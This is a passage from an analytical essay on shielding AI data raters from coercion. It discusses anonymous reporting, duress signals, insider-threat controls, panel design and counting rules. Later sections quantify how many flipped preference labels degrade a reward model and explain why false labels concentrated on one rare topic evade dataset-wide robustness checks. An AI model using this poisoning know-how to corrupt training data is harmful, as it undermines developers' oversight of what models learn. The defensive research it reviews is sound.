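The same protection could help people who make false accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest giving witnesses enough cover that they start to complain, then raising both probabilities in proportion so that λ stays the same. In their model, any resulting change in the share of complaints means that corruption has fallen by at least that much, even if some complaints are malicious.

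In the analogy to raters, the official is anyone who demands a particular label, and the investigation is any reaction he can notice, such as a phone call or a cancelled batch of work. If a platform reacts only when a rater complains, he can tell from the reaction that she complained.

### Recording some reports at random

A platform can give raters cover by adding false reports when it records their answers. Suppose it asks 100 raters whether anyone has pressured them. The software records every "yes" as given and changes each "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2. Anyone with a recorded "yes" can then say that the software put it there.

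Suppose 5 of 100 raters are under pressure and all 5 report it. The software will also record reports for about 20% of the other 95, or 19 raters, which makes 24 reports. If someone steals the list and picks a name from it, the chance that this person really reported pressure is 5/24, or about 21%.

The platform can still estimate how many raters reported pressure. If T raters answered yes, the expected number of recorded reports is:

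T + 0.2 × (100 − T) = 20 + 0.8T

With 24 recorded reports, the estimate is T = (24 − 20)/0.8 = 5.

Chance makes this estimate imprecise. If the software decides separately for each rater, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 4.9 raters, nearly as large as the number being estimated. The estimate is much more precise if the software chooses exactly 20 of the 100 raters in advance and records a yes for them whatever they answer. The only uncertainty is then how many of those 20 would have said yes anyway, and the standard deviation falls to about 1.1. But fixing the number protects raters less in small groups. A coercer who knows that the software picks exactly one member of a five-person team will know from two recorded yeses that someone on the team answered yes.

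The 21% figure also assumes that the person reading the list has no particular suspect, which isn't true of someone who has threatened a rater. Suppose he already thought there was a 50% chance that she would report him. If he sees her name on the list, that chance rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. Random recording therefore protects her well against a stranger who obtains the list but much less against her coercer, so he must not see individual records.

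An older method, randomised response, leaves the randomness to the person answering. She rolls a die in private, says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. But frightened people can ignore the die and always say no, and then every yes looks genuine rather than the result of a roll. Having software randomise the recorded answers avoids this problem, but people have to trust whoever runs the software.

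### The experiment at a garment maker

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested random recording at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University surveyed 2,245 workers from two factories by phone, outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

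The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to random recording, which turned 20% of no answers into yes. Interviewers told the second group that a yes would always be recorded as a yes, that the system would sometimes change a no to a yes, and that at least one in five answers would therefore appear as a yes. The researchers also tested two other ways of building trust. Some interviewers first chatted with workers about family and hobbies, and some didn't ask which team the worker belonged to.

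After correcting for the false reports, Boudreau and colleagues found that random recording increased all three kinds of report:

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the comparison group | Increase with random recording |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out team names had a clear effect on its own. Random recording may have worked better when combined with them, but the evidence was only suggestive.

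The answers also showed how isolated victims were. About 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. A company that waits for two complaints before acting would miss most cases. A rating project with the same rule could easily miss a coercer who targeted only one person.

Some of the increase could have come from confusion. In the random recording group, 8.8% of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Boudreau and colleagues reran the analysis as if all these workers had answered no to the harassment questions, and the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

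It is harder to tell why the method worked. The script also included a reassurance that it was safe to report a problem, which may have mattered more than the arithmetic. But the script doesn't seem to have made workers more open in general. When interviewers directly asked everyone, right after the harassment questions, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, workers in both groups reported this about equally often. To settle the question, the researchers suggest testing a version that uses the same reassuring words but turns only one answer in a hundred into a yes.

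The study had no independent record of who had been harassed, so it can't rule out false accusations. Workers also had little to gain from lying, because the company received only totals and punished no one on the basis of the answers. The incentives would change if a report could keep a supervisor from being promoted.

The method also depends on staff following the procedure. One interviewer entered answers incorrectly, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that interviewer's surveys.

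A developer could use a survey like this to estimate how common pressure is among thousands of raters, but it would be much less useful for a small group of experts. If one of a dozen graders were under pressure and a separate random decision were made for each grader, the estimated number under pressure would have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The developer also couldn't use the survey to identify which rater needs help. In the example with 24 recorded reports, the platform would have to contact all 24 raters to reach the 5 who had asked for help.

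### A duress signal for a rating interface

A panic password for raters could use the five-word scheme. A rater would choose her password in a private meeting when she joined, and under threat she would sign in with any other five dictionary words. Her screen, tasks and pay would stay the same. A visible "can't judge" button wouldn't replace the panic password, because the coercer could forbid her to press it.

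The server would then secretly mark all her labels from that day, including any she gave under her real password. A coercer would gain nothing by demanding several logins, since using the panic password once would mark them all. But someone who only wants to silence a strict rater could use this rule to get her labels excluded, so the platform would have to let her rate the items again once she was safe.

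The signal should go to people who have no stake in the label, which rules out the vendor's managers and the team that wants to release the model. A small office outside both could receive it, with the power to pause a release and contact the rater. Clark and Hengartner assume that whoever runs the server is honest and isn't working with the coercer, which is a poor assumption when the employer is applying the pressure. A vendor that records a rater's keystrokes would also know her usual password and notice a different one. Panic passwords are therefore better suited to threats from outsiders. A rater under pressure from her employer would do better with a survey run by an independent organisation, and she may also need legal protection as a whistleblower.

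The office could hide its response to a signal by calling every rater once a week, so that a coercer would learn nothing from the fact that a rater got a call. This would be practical for a dozen safety experts but expensive for a workforce like the 6,400 raters behind NVIDIA's dataset. A larger platform could call a random sample each week along with anyone who had sent a signal, though each call would then give the coercer some evidence that the rater had signalled.

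The office would also need to decide what to do with labels she had already given, since the pressure may have started before she dared to signal. It could set aside every label she had given since she last confirmed, in a private conversation, that she was safe, and ask other raters to judge those items. If she later said some of the labels were her own honest judgments, the platform could restore them.

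All this is easy only before training. Once a reward model has learned from a label, deleting the label from the dataset doesn't remove its influence, and the developer may have to retrain the model. A fixed delay of, say, two weeks between collecting labels and using them would give raters time to report pressure.

If only one person approves a model and she secretly signals that she is being coerced, cancelling the release could reveal the signal to the coercer. The company could instead send every approval to a second reviewer, who judges the model on its merits without knowing whether the first person signalled. The coercer then couldn't tell from a halted release whether she had signalled.

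## The view that raters should be protected as trusted insiders

A duress signal helps only after someone has threatened a rater, and only if she dares to send it. Security professionals try to act earlier. They call anyone with legitimate access to something valuable an insider, and a coerced rater is one. Her login is genuine, her work looks ordinary, and a firewall can't stop her from choosing the wrong answer. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* lists "externally coerced" rule breakers as insider threats, alongside malicious and careless ones.

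The profession's usual tools are vetting people, giving each person only the access her job needs (least privilege), dividing sensitive tasks among several people (separation of duties), watching for unusual behaviour, and helping staff under strain. Most of the experience with these tools comes from cases of theft, sabotage and spying, so applying them to labels is again an analogy.

### What an insider-threat program contains

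In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every US agency with classified computer networks to run an insider-threat program. Minimum standards followed in 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduce both. Contractors fall under the rules too. Each agency must:

- put a senior official in charge of the program
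- have one team collect and analyse information from security, personnel, computing and law enforcement offices, including payroll files, travel records and polygraph results where relevant
- monitor what people do on classified networks, after they sign an agreement that acknowledges the monitoring
- train staff within 30 days of their start and every year after that, including in how adversaries recruit insiders
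- give staff a secure electronic way to report concerns

Only authorised staff may see the monitoring records, and the order forbids agencies to use these programs against lawful whistleblowing.

Warning signs are often spread across different offices, which is the reason for a central team. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how the US Army and the FBI failed to recognize Major Nidal Hasan as a threat before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. His colleagues had heard him justify suicide bombing, and an FBI-led task force had his emails to a suspected terrorist, but nobody connected the two. Similarly, a vendor might know that a rater has suddenly asked for an advance on her pay, while only the developer can see that her labels have changed.

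The best-known guide for private organisations is the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from the CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) base the seventh edition on more than 3,000 incidents. Their 22 recommended practices include reducing stress at work and using positive incentives, and they report less insider misbehaviour where employees feel supported by the organisation. But their collection covers only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It can't show how common coercion is, because it leaves out people who acted under threat and whom no court blamed.

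*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, turns the same ideas into a catalogue of controls. Its guidance on separation of duties, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces, says that the people who manage access to a system shouldn't also run its audits. Under a similar rule on a rating platform, a manager who assigns and pays raters would have no say in which labels to discard.

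### The two-person rule

Another NIST control, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve an action before it can happen. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, traces the idea to the protection of money and valuables in the nineteenth century.

The US Air Force applies the strictest version. Nobody may be alone in certain areas around nuclear weapons, and each person there must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised act quickly. Pedersen found no such requirement in a Navy-sponsored report from 1979, and he reads the later wording as an admission that watching a colleague isn't enough. NIST's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* similarly requires both people involved in a change to an important system to have the skill to judge whether it is correct. A second signature adds very little if one reviewer tests an AI model and the other reads only her summary.

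The rule also assumes that coercing one person doesn't make it easier to coerce the other. Suppose a coercer has a 5% chance of succeeding with any one reviewer. If his attempts on two reviewers are independent, he succeeds with both one time in 400. If success with the first raises his chance with the second to 50%, perhaps because she tells him who her colleague is, he succeeds with both one time in 40.

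Two British robberies show how badly the assumption can fail. In 1983 robbers entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport and poured flammable liquid over the only two guards who could together open the vault. They stole about three tons of gold. As Pedersen recounts, an employee had told them which guards to threaten. In 2004 a gang held the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, and the officials let them take £26.5 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the officials of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.

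Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

NIST proposes rotating dual-authorization duties among different people to counter collusion (text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*). A developer could go further and draw two reviewers at random from a pool of ten when a model is ready for final review. There are 45 possible pairs, so a coercer who already controls two of the ten has a one in 45 chance that both are drawn. The coercer could still wait for the draw and then threaten the pair, so it is important to keep their names secret and the review short. A small company may also lack ten people who can judge the evidence.

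Under dual authorisation, a coercer must sway both reviewers to get a dangerous model approved, but can still block a release by swaying just one. Wrongly blocking a release is usually safer than wrongly approving one, though a competitor might find a block worth paying for.

### Personnel reliability programs

Since two-person control depends on the people in the pair, the US military also checks them continuously. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a certifying official to keep observing everyone in the program, and members to report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The official can see members' medical, police, employment and credit records. If someone works where nobody routinely observes her, the official needs a specific plan to make up for it, which might include extra interviews and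 credit checks. The manual also limits such posts to the minimum the mission needs.

Two features of the program would transfer well to raters. The official can suspend someone from sensitive duties, for example because of short-term stress, without starting to remove her from the program. And when a member has reported a sexual assault in confidence, a medical officer can arrange a suspension without telling the official why. Similarly, a model reviewer whose family was under threat could tell a counsellor, who would take her off the review without giving a reason. If reviewers who weren't under threat also rotated off at unpredictable times, a coercer would learn little from her absence.

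The program's standards of character would suit raters poorly. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) lists emotional stability, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" among them. An AI company that required a positive attitude towards its products would lose some of its strictest judges, even without outside pressure. Even a neutral-sounding test of stability or debt could distort the results when raters are supposed to represent a community.

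Vetting also does little against coercion. It can keep out someone who takes the job to corrupt the labels, and it may reveal debts that a briber could exploit. But Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check or monitoring system can stop people from acting to protect their families.

### Release reviewers and remote contractors

Nuclear programs spend heavily on a limited number of people. An AI developer could do the same for the few staff who approve model releases, but not for thousands of contractors it may never meet. A reasonable division would look like this:

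| Control | A few staff who approve releases | Thousands of remote contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Background checks and regular private interviews | Identity checks, mainly so that one person can't enrol under several names |
| Least privilege | Access only to the release under review | Access only to assigned items, with no choice of item |
| Dual authorisation | Two qualified reviewers from a rotating pool | Too costly for every label, so the platform relies on majority panels |
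| Watching for trouble | Managers and counsellors who know each person | Automated checks of logins and assignments |
| Support | Paid leave from reviewing and help with family security | An independent helpline, and pay while someone looks into a report |

For contractors, random assignment is probably the cheapest useful control. If NVIDIA's 6,400 raters were interchangeable and five of them judged each item, any one rater would have about a one in 1,300 chance of receiving a particular item. A coercer targeting that item would have to control many raters. Random assignment gives much less protection against a coercer who wants a general bias, such as a preference for one company's products, because relevant items will keep reaching the raters he controls.

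Supporting raters may matter as much as any restriction on them. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. They recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses, none of which costs much. The figure doesn't apply directly to coerced raters, because they act out of fear rather than the anger that drives saboteurs. But a rater who trusts her employer is more likely to tell someone about a threat.

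### What AI developers cover today

Developers already use some of these controls, mainly to protect their models. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access would give a colleague a business reason and receive it for a limited time. In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation among its measures against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its security standard at the time covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state.

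Raters received attention later, after a failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms during eleven months when the company's biological weapons filters were not running there. Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models, including one of the company's most capable, outside their assigned work.

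These faults all concern raters who might misuse a model. A company could fix them all and still have no protection for a rater who is ordered to approve a bad answer. Better screening and tighter access would help with both problems, but no one will look for coerced labels until someone lists them as a risk.

### Why most alarms would be false

Monitoring software might flag a rater who suddenly works at night, logs in from a new device or starts to disagree with her colleagues on one topic. Suppose a platform has 10,000 raters, 10 of whom are being coerced. Its detector catches 90% of coerced raters and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

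- Correct flags: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False flags: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of flags that are correct: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of twelve flagged raters would have done nothing unusual under pressure, even though the detector seems accurate. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below one in a thousand. If the platform ran the detector every week and false alarms occurred at random, about 41% of honest raters would be flagged at least once in a year.

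High figures from past cases can make this problem easy to miss. Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague, which corresponds to the 90% in the example. To judge how useful such worries are, we would also need to know how many harmless employees had caused them, and a study of saboteurs can't show that.

False alarms also wear out the people who have to answer them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium, and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The guards had stopped checking them, so the protesters had time to hammer on the wall of the storage building.

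A second check can help a great deal. If the platform followed each flag with another test of the same accuracy, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, about eight coerced raters and one honest rater would remain flagged. But the mistakes would overlap, since a rater with a sick child may work odd hours and sound anxious on the phone. As with duress signals, the first response should not harm the rater if the flag is wrong, which rules out suspension without pay.

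With a dozen release reviewers, the same weekly detector would produce about six false alarms a year. Most flags would still be wrong if coercion were equally rare, but six conversations a year would be a small burden.

### Records that a coercer could demand

Monitoring can also create the pressure it is meant to detect. Data workers already complain about surveillance, and a rater who knows that software flags unusual judgments has a reason to agree with everyone else. If the program records her labels or her screen, a coercer could use the records to check that she obeyed, which is the kind of proof that cryptographers try to eliminate from voting systems. He could get the records by making her request her own file or by bribing someone on the security team. Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his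 own name to see whether anyone suspected him. A vendor's manager with similar access could find out which raters had complained about him.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it doesn't require access to raters' labels. A program could record who logged in, when and from which device, and which items each rater received, but not the rater's answers, keystrokes or screen. Such a log would still reveal a stolen password, a shared account or an attempt to reach items outside a rater's assignment. NIST's catalogue includes a control for limiting personal details in audit records, and the US standards restrict who may see monitoring results.

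This is a good reply to much of the objection, but it has two weaknesses. A rater who keeps her usual hours and computer while obeying a coercer produces a normal access log, so the detector would probably catch far fewer than 90% of coerced raters. The log could also expose a rater who defies a coercer. If she approves an answer while he watches and returns at midnight to rate it again in private, a record of the second visit gives her away even though it doesn't contain her label. A platform that lets raters change their ratings in secret would have to leave those visits out of the log, or make every rater's log look as if they had returned.

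## The view that no single rater should be able to decide the result

Vetting and monitoring will miss some coerced raters, so statisticians assume that some raters are compromised, meaning their labels follow someone else's wishes. They look for panels and counting rules that give the right result despite those labels.

Suppose five raters judge an answer by majority vote, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are compromised is:

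10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If each rater is compromised 10% of the time, independently of the others, a coercer would control the majority on 0.86% of five-rater panels. But if the pressure is correlated, perhaps because all five raters have the same manager, it might compromise all of them together 10% of the time. Each rater would be compromised as often as before, but the coercer would now control 10% of panels, so the four extra raters would add no protection.

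The hope that larger panels are safer goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters act independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then majority votes become more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies what happens when voters aren't independent. In the standard model, each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgment.

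A coercer can influence a group of raters as a leader would. Suppose each rater follows the coercer with probability π, the coercer always wants the wrong label, and raters who don't follow the coercer are right 80% of the time. Each rater is then right with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), which falls below one half once π exceeds 0.375. Beyond that point, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

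### How many independent votes a panel contains

Most pressure falls somewhere between striking raters separately and striking them all together. Statisticians describe it with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if raters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of n raters is worth this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each rater errs with probability q, one rater's error has variance q(1 − q). Adding up n raters gives n of these variances, plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρq(1 − q) each. The variance of the panel's average error is therefore:

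q(1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent raters, the variance would be q(1 − q)/m, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same variance to estimate how often a majority of AI agents will be right.

With five raters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the panel has 5/3, or 1.67, effective votes. Adding raters cannot raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2. Suppose half of all panels face pressure that reaches everyone or no one, and the other half face pressure that affects each rater independently. If each rater has a 10% chance of being compromised in either case, the correlation is 0.5, and a majority of five is compromised 5.4% of the time. With 101 raters, this falls only to 5%.

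*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this loss on language questions that 100 people had already answered. Nine AI models from seven developers provided only 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes. For the same questions, every ten people provided an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Nobody was pressuring those people, so correlated pressure on raters would add to this correlation.

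Even a low correlation can mean that an opinion leader has a lot of influence. Karge shows that if the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation ρ equals π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. A correlation of 0.09 would then mean that each voter copies the leader 30% of the time.

Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine AI judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. As new judgments come in, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, continues to allow that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

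Combining the judges' votes in more sophisticated ways doesn't recover the lost independent votes. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes, but the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. A developer that wants more independent votes has to choose its raters differently.

### Drawing the panel

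Raters who share an employer, a manager or a country can come under the same pressure, and shared strain at work can also push their labels the same way. The natural rule is to draw each panel across all three. Suppose each vendor has an independent 10% chance of pressuring all its raters to give the same wrong label:

| Where the five raters come from | Chance of a compromised majority |
|---|---|
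| All from one vendor | 10% |
| Three from one vendor, two from another | 10% |
| Two, two and one from three vendors | 2.8% |
| One from each of five vendors | 0.86% |

Adding a second vendor doesn't help here, because the vendor with three seats still decides the result. So no single employer, manager or country should supply a majority of any panel. NVIDIA's two vendors seem to have handled separate sets of prompts, so its panels probably resembled the one in the first row.

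Raters with different employers don't necessarily judge independently. Studies of AI judges offer some evidence of this, if we treat the developer as the employer. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the judges came from different developers. Two rating vendors might likewise share a subcontractor or a training guide. They also work for the same developer, so using several vendors can't protect raters if that developer pressures all of them.

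Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing some raters can reverse a panel's majority verdict. A developer could therefore get the verdict it wanted, without pressuring anyone, by choosing whom to remove after seeing the labels. To prevent this, it should set its rules for excluding raters before it sees any labels.

### Keeping assignments random and hidden

Random assignment protects a panel as long as the platform hides the assignments until the work begins. If a coercer controls 64 of 6,400 raters, his chance of holding a majority on a given five-person panel is about one in 100,000. If he controls four of only 20 specialists, the chance rises to 3.2%.

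Scientific conferences have tried similar defences, because some reviewers arrange to judge each other's papers and trade high scores. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a lottery that caps each reviewer's chance of being assigned any particular paper. On data from one machine learning conference, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and the papers. The method can also keep reviewers from the same institution or region off the same paper.

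AAAI, a large conference, used rules of this kind in 2021. According to *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), it stopped pairs of reviewers from judging each other's papers and restricted which countries a paper's reviewers could come from.

Random assignment also makes bribes harder to enforce. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models reviewers who meet online and promise to request each other's papers. Under random assignment, a partner who never requested the paper looks the same as one who requested it and lost the draw. A bribed rater could similarly claim that she never received the item, if the briber can't see her screen or the assignment records.

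The lottery is often easier to run for raters than for reviewers. A platform with thousands of interchangeable raters can keep drawing until a panel satisfies every rule about employers, managers and countries. There is less choice for expert work, since few people may be qualified to judge the item. The developer or an outside body should draw the panel, because a vendor that assigns the work knows the panel in advance.

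### Rules for counting the votes

A panel can also require more than a simple majority. If approval needs four votes out of five, independent pressure at the 10% rate can force an approval only 0.05% of the time. But, as with dual authorisation, blocking becomes easier, because any two raters can stop an approval and 8.1% of panels would contain at least two compromised raters.

Raters may also distort their labels when no one is coercing them, to get a model they like better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters with different preferences and a developer that wants to maximise their average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she prefers by misreporting what she likes.

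Their appendix gives a simple example of a method that fails this test. An answer has two qualities, which we can call accuracy and friendliness. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about friendliness.

- Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, so the raters' total satisfaction is 1.
- Answer B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness, so the total is 3/4.

If both raters are honest, the developer trains the model to give A. But suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy. Her reported score for A drops from 1/2 to 0, which cuts A's total to 1/2, while B stays at 3/4. The developer now chooses B, which rater 1 prefers.

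Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with what the group wants. In their construction, the rater exaggerates her view of a feature that nobody truly cares about, and the trained model gives the group almost no benefit.

A second theorem shows that full protection can also make the model much worse. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters performs k times worse than the best possible model, so with five raters it reaches only 20% of the achievable satisfaction. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem about voting. A strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be bad.

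Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate each rater's preferences separately, as a list of weights on features of the answer.
2. Around each estimate, mark the range of weights that her labels can't rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every possibility within those ranges.
4. For each possible model, work out the lowest satisfaction consistent with those medians, and choose the model for which this is highest.

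The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last rater reports 10 instead, the average jumps from 0.4 to 2.28, but the median stays at 0.4. The upper bound on what a rater can gain by lying also shrinks as she labels more comparisons, and it halves when she labels four times as many.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature of the model independently of the others. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the full range of possible models. NVIDIA's dataset had at most about 30 labels per rater on average, which is very little data for estimating one person's preferences over many features.

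Strategyproofness removes a rater's own reason to lie, but a coerced rater lies to avoid harm, and no counting rule changes that. The median still helps because one false report can't move it far, but a coercer who controls more than half of the raters also controls the median.

Ordinary RLHF may be less fragile than the worst case suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that preferences are weighted sums of features, but its model answers in proportion to the support for each option, whereas Kleine Buening's always maximizes the average. A model trained on pooled labels then has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and following her choice. If raters always choose the option they prefer, none can gain by lying.

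Under this rule, a coercer who controls 10% of the labels on each question gets roughly 10% of the influence. The worst case is still bad, because a majority's weak preference can override a minority's very strong one. But on four real datasets, including choices between AI answers, picking raters at random lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit.

Other research shows that people can steer what a model learns by submitting deliberately false labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that platforms should account for this when choosing their incentives, sampling and counting rules.

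### How many false labels it takes

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much label corruption it takes to degrade a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the results. Wu mainly measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers on clean test data.

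For a model with 86 million parameters, the signal's strength, measured by the margin, halved when 16.3% of the labels were false. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap between the scores shrinks. A developer that monitors only accuracy could miss substantial corruption.

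Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers increased. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

Which pairs get false labels matters as much as how many do. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while reversing them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. False labels on close pairs are also the hardest to distinguish from honest differences of opinion, so developers have good reason to assign extra raters to those pairs.

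Panels raise the number of labels a coercer must falsify to change a given share of verdicts. If five raters vote on each pair and would all agree when honest, about 30% of individual labels must be false, at random, to reverse 16.3% of the verdicts, and about 40% to reverse 32.6%. Combining labels before training can also make learning more robust. Cheng and Duchi (2025) prove in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that a learning method can still find the best classifier from combined labels in cases where standard training on raw labels fails because its assumptions are slightly wrong.

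These thresholds are only a rough guide to real pipelines. Wu used small models and didn't run the full reinforcement learning stage, and the original data already contained many doubtful labels. Most of the tests also spread the false labels at random, whereas a coercer usually wants a particular result on a particular subject.

### When few raters see the topic

Suppose 40 of 40,000 items concern the safety of one company's product, and five raters judge each item. A coercer who controls three of the raters on each of those 40 items controls only 120 of the 200,000 labels, or 0.06%, but decides everything the model learns about the product from this dataset. The model's overall accuracy falls by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A counting rule that tolerates 10% false labels across the whole dataset offers no protection if 60% of the labels on one topic are false.

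Taking a median over all raters doesn't solve the problem. If only six of 100 raters have judged the topic, the guesses of the other 94, who have given no information about it, determine the median. If the median covers only those six, four compromised raters can set it. Rules that drop unusual raters can make matters worse, since the few honest specialists may be the ones dropped.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, found the same difficulty among auditors who test whether an AI model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor has questions from a different population, so an honest auditor may report unusual results. Medians and trimmed averages, which drop the most extreme reports, discard some honest reports along with the dishonest ones.

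Their alternative compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's own earlier reports and gives less weight to anyone who becomes inconsistent. With 23% of auditors dishonest, it kept the error in the measured gap between groups at 0.02 to 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for the standard robust methods. A similar check could detect a rater who suddenly changes her standards on one topic, but it would probably miss one who was under pressure from her first day. The method also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, whereas someone coercing several raters would make them coordinate.

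Rare problems are hard to catch even without pressure. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed more, and the miss rate rose with the size of the panel. In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, people missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the test items with known answers showed one than when 20% did. Developers could likewise include more dangerous answers in the test items for raters who rarely see one.

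Majority voting can also discard the judgment of the only rater who understood the problem. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives, particularly in judgments of toxicity and safety. Even experts disagreed in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where they rated AI answers about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and averaging their scores produced labels that matched no expert's judgment.

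When raters split on a rare or dangerous topic, a developer could send the item to a second panel with different employers and managers, or to an independent auditor for a back-check. The second panel will probably split as well if the first disagreement was honest, but it is likely to reach a different result if the first one came from pressure on one employer's raters.

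## The view that independent auditors should re-check ratings

Panels protect a verdict while raters are giving it. Supporters of audits also want someone with no stake in the result to re-check the labels afterwards and find the false ones. A coercer who controls a whole panel would then still have to get past an auditor chosen only after the raters had given their labels.

Auditors can plant test items with known answers, ask a second person to re-rate a real item, or look for sudden changes in a rater's record.

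### Test items with known answers

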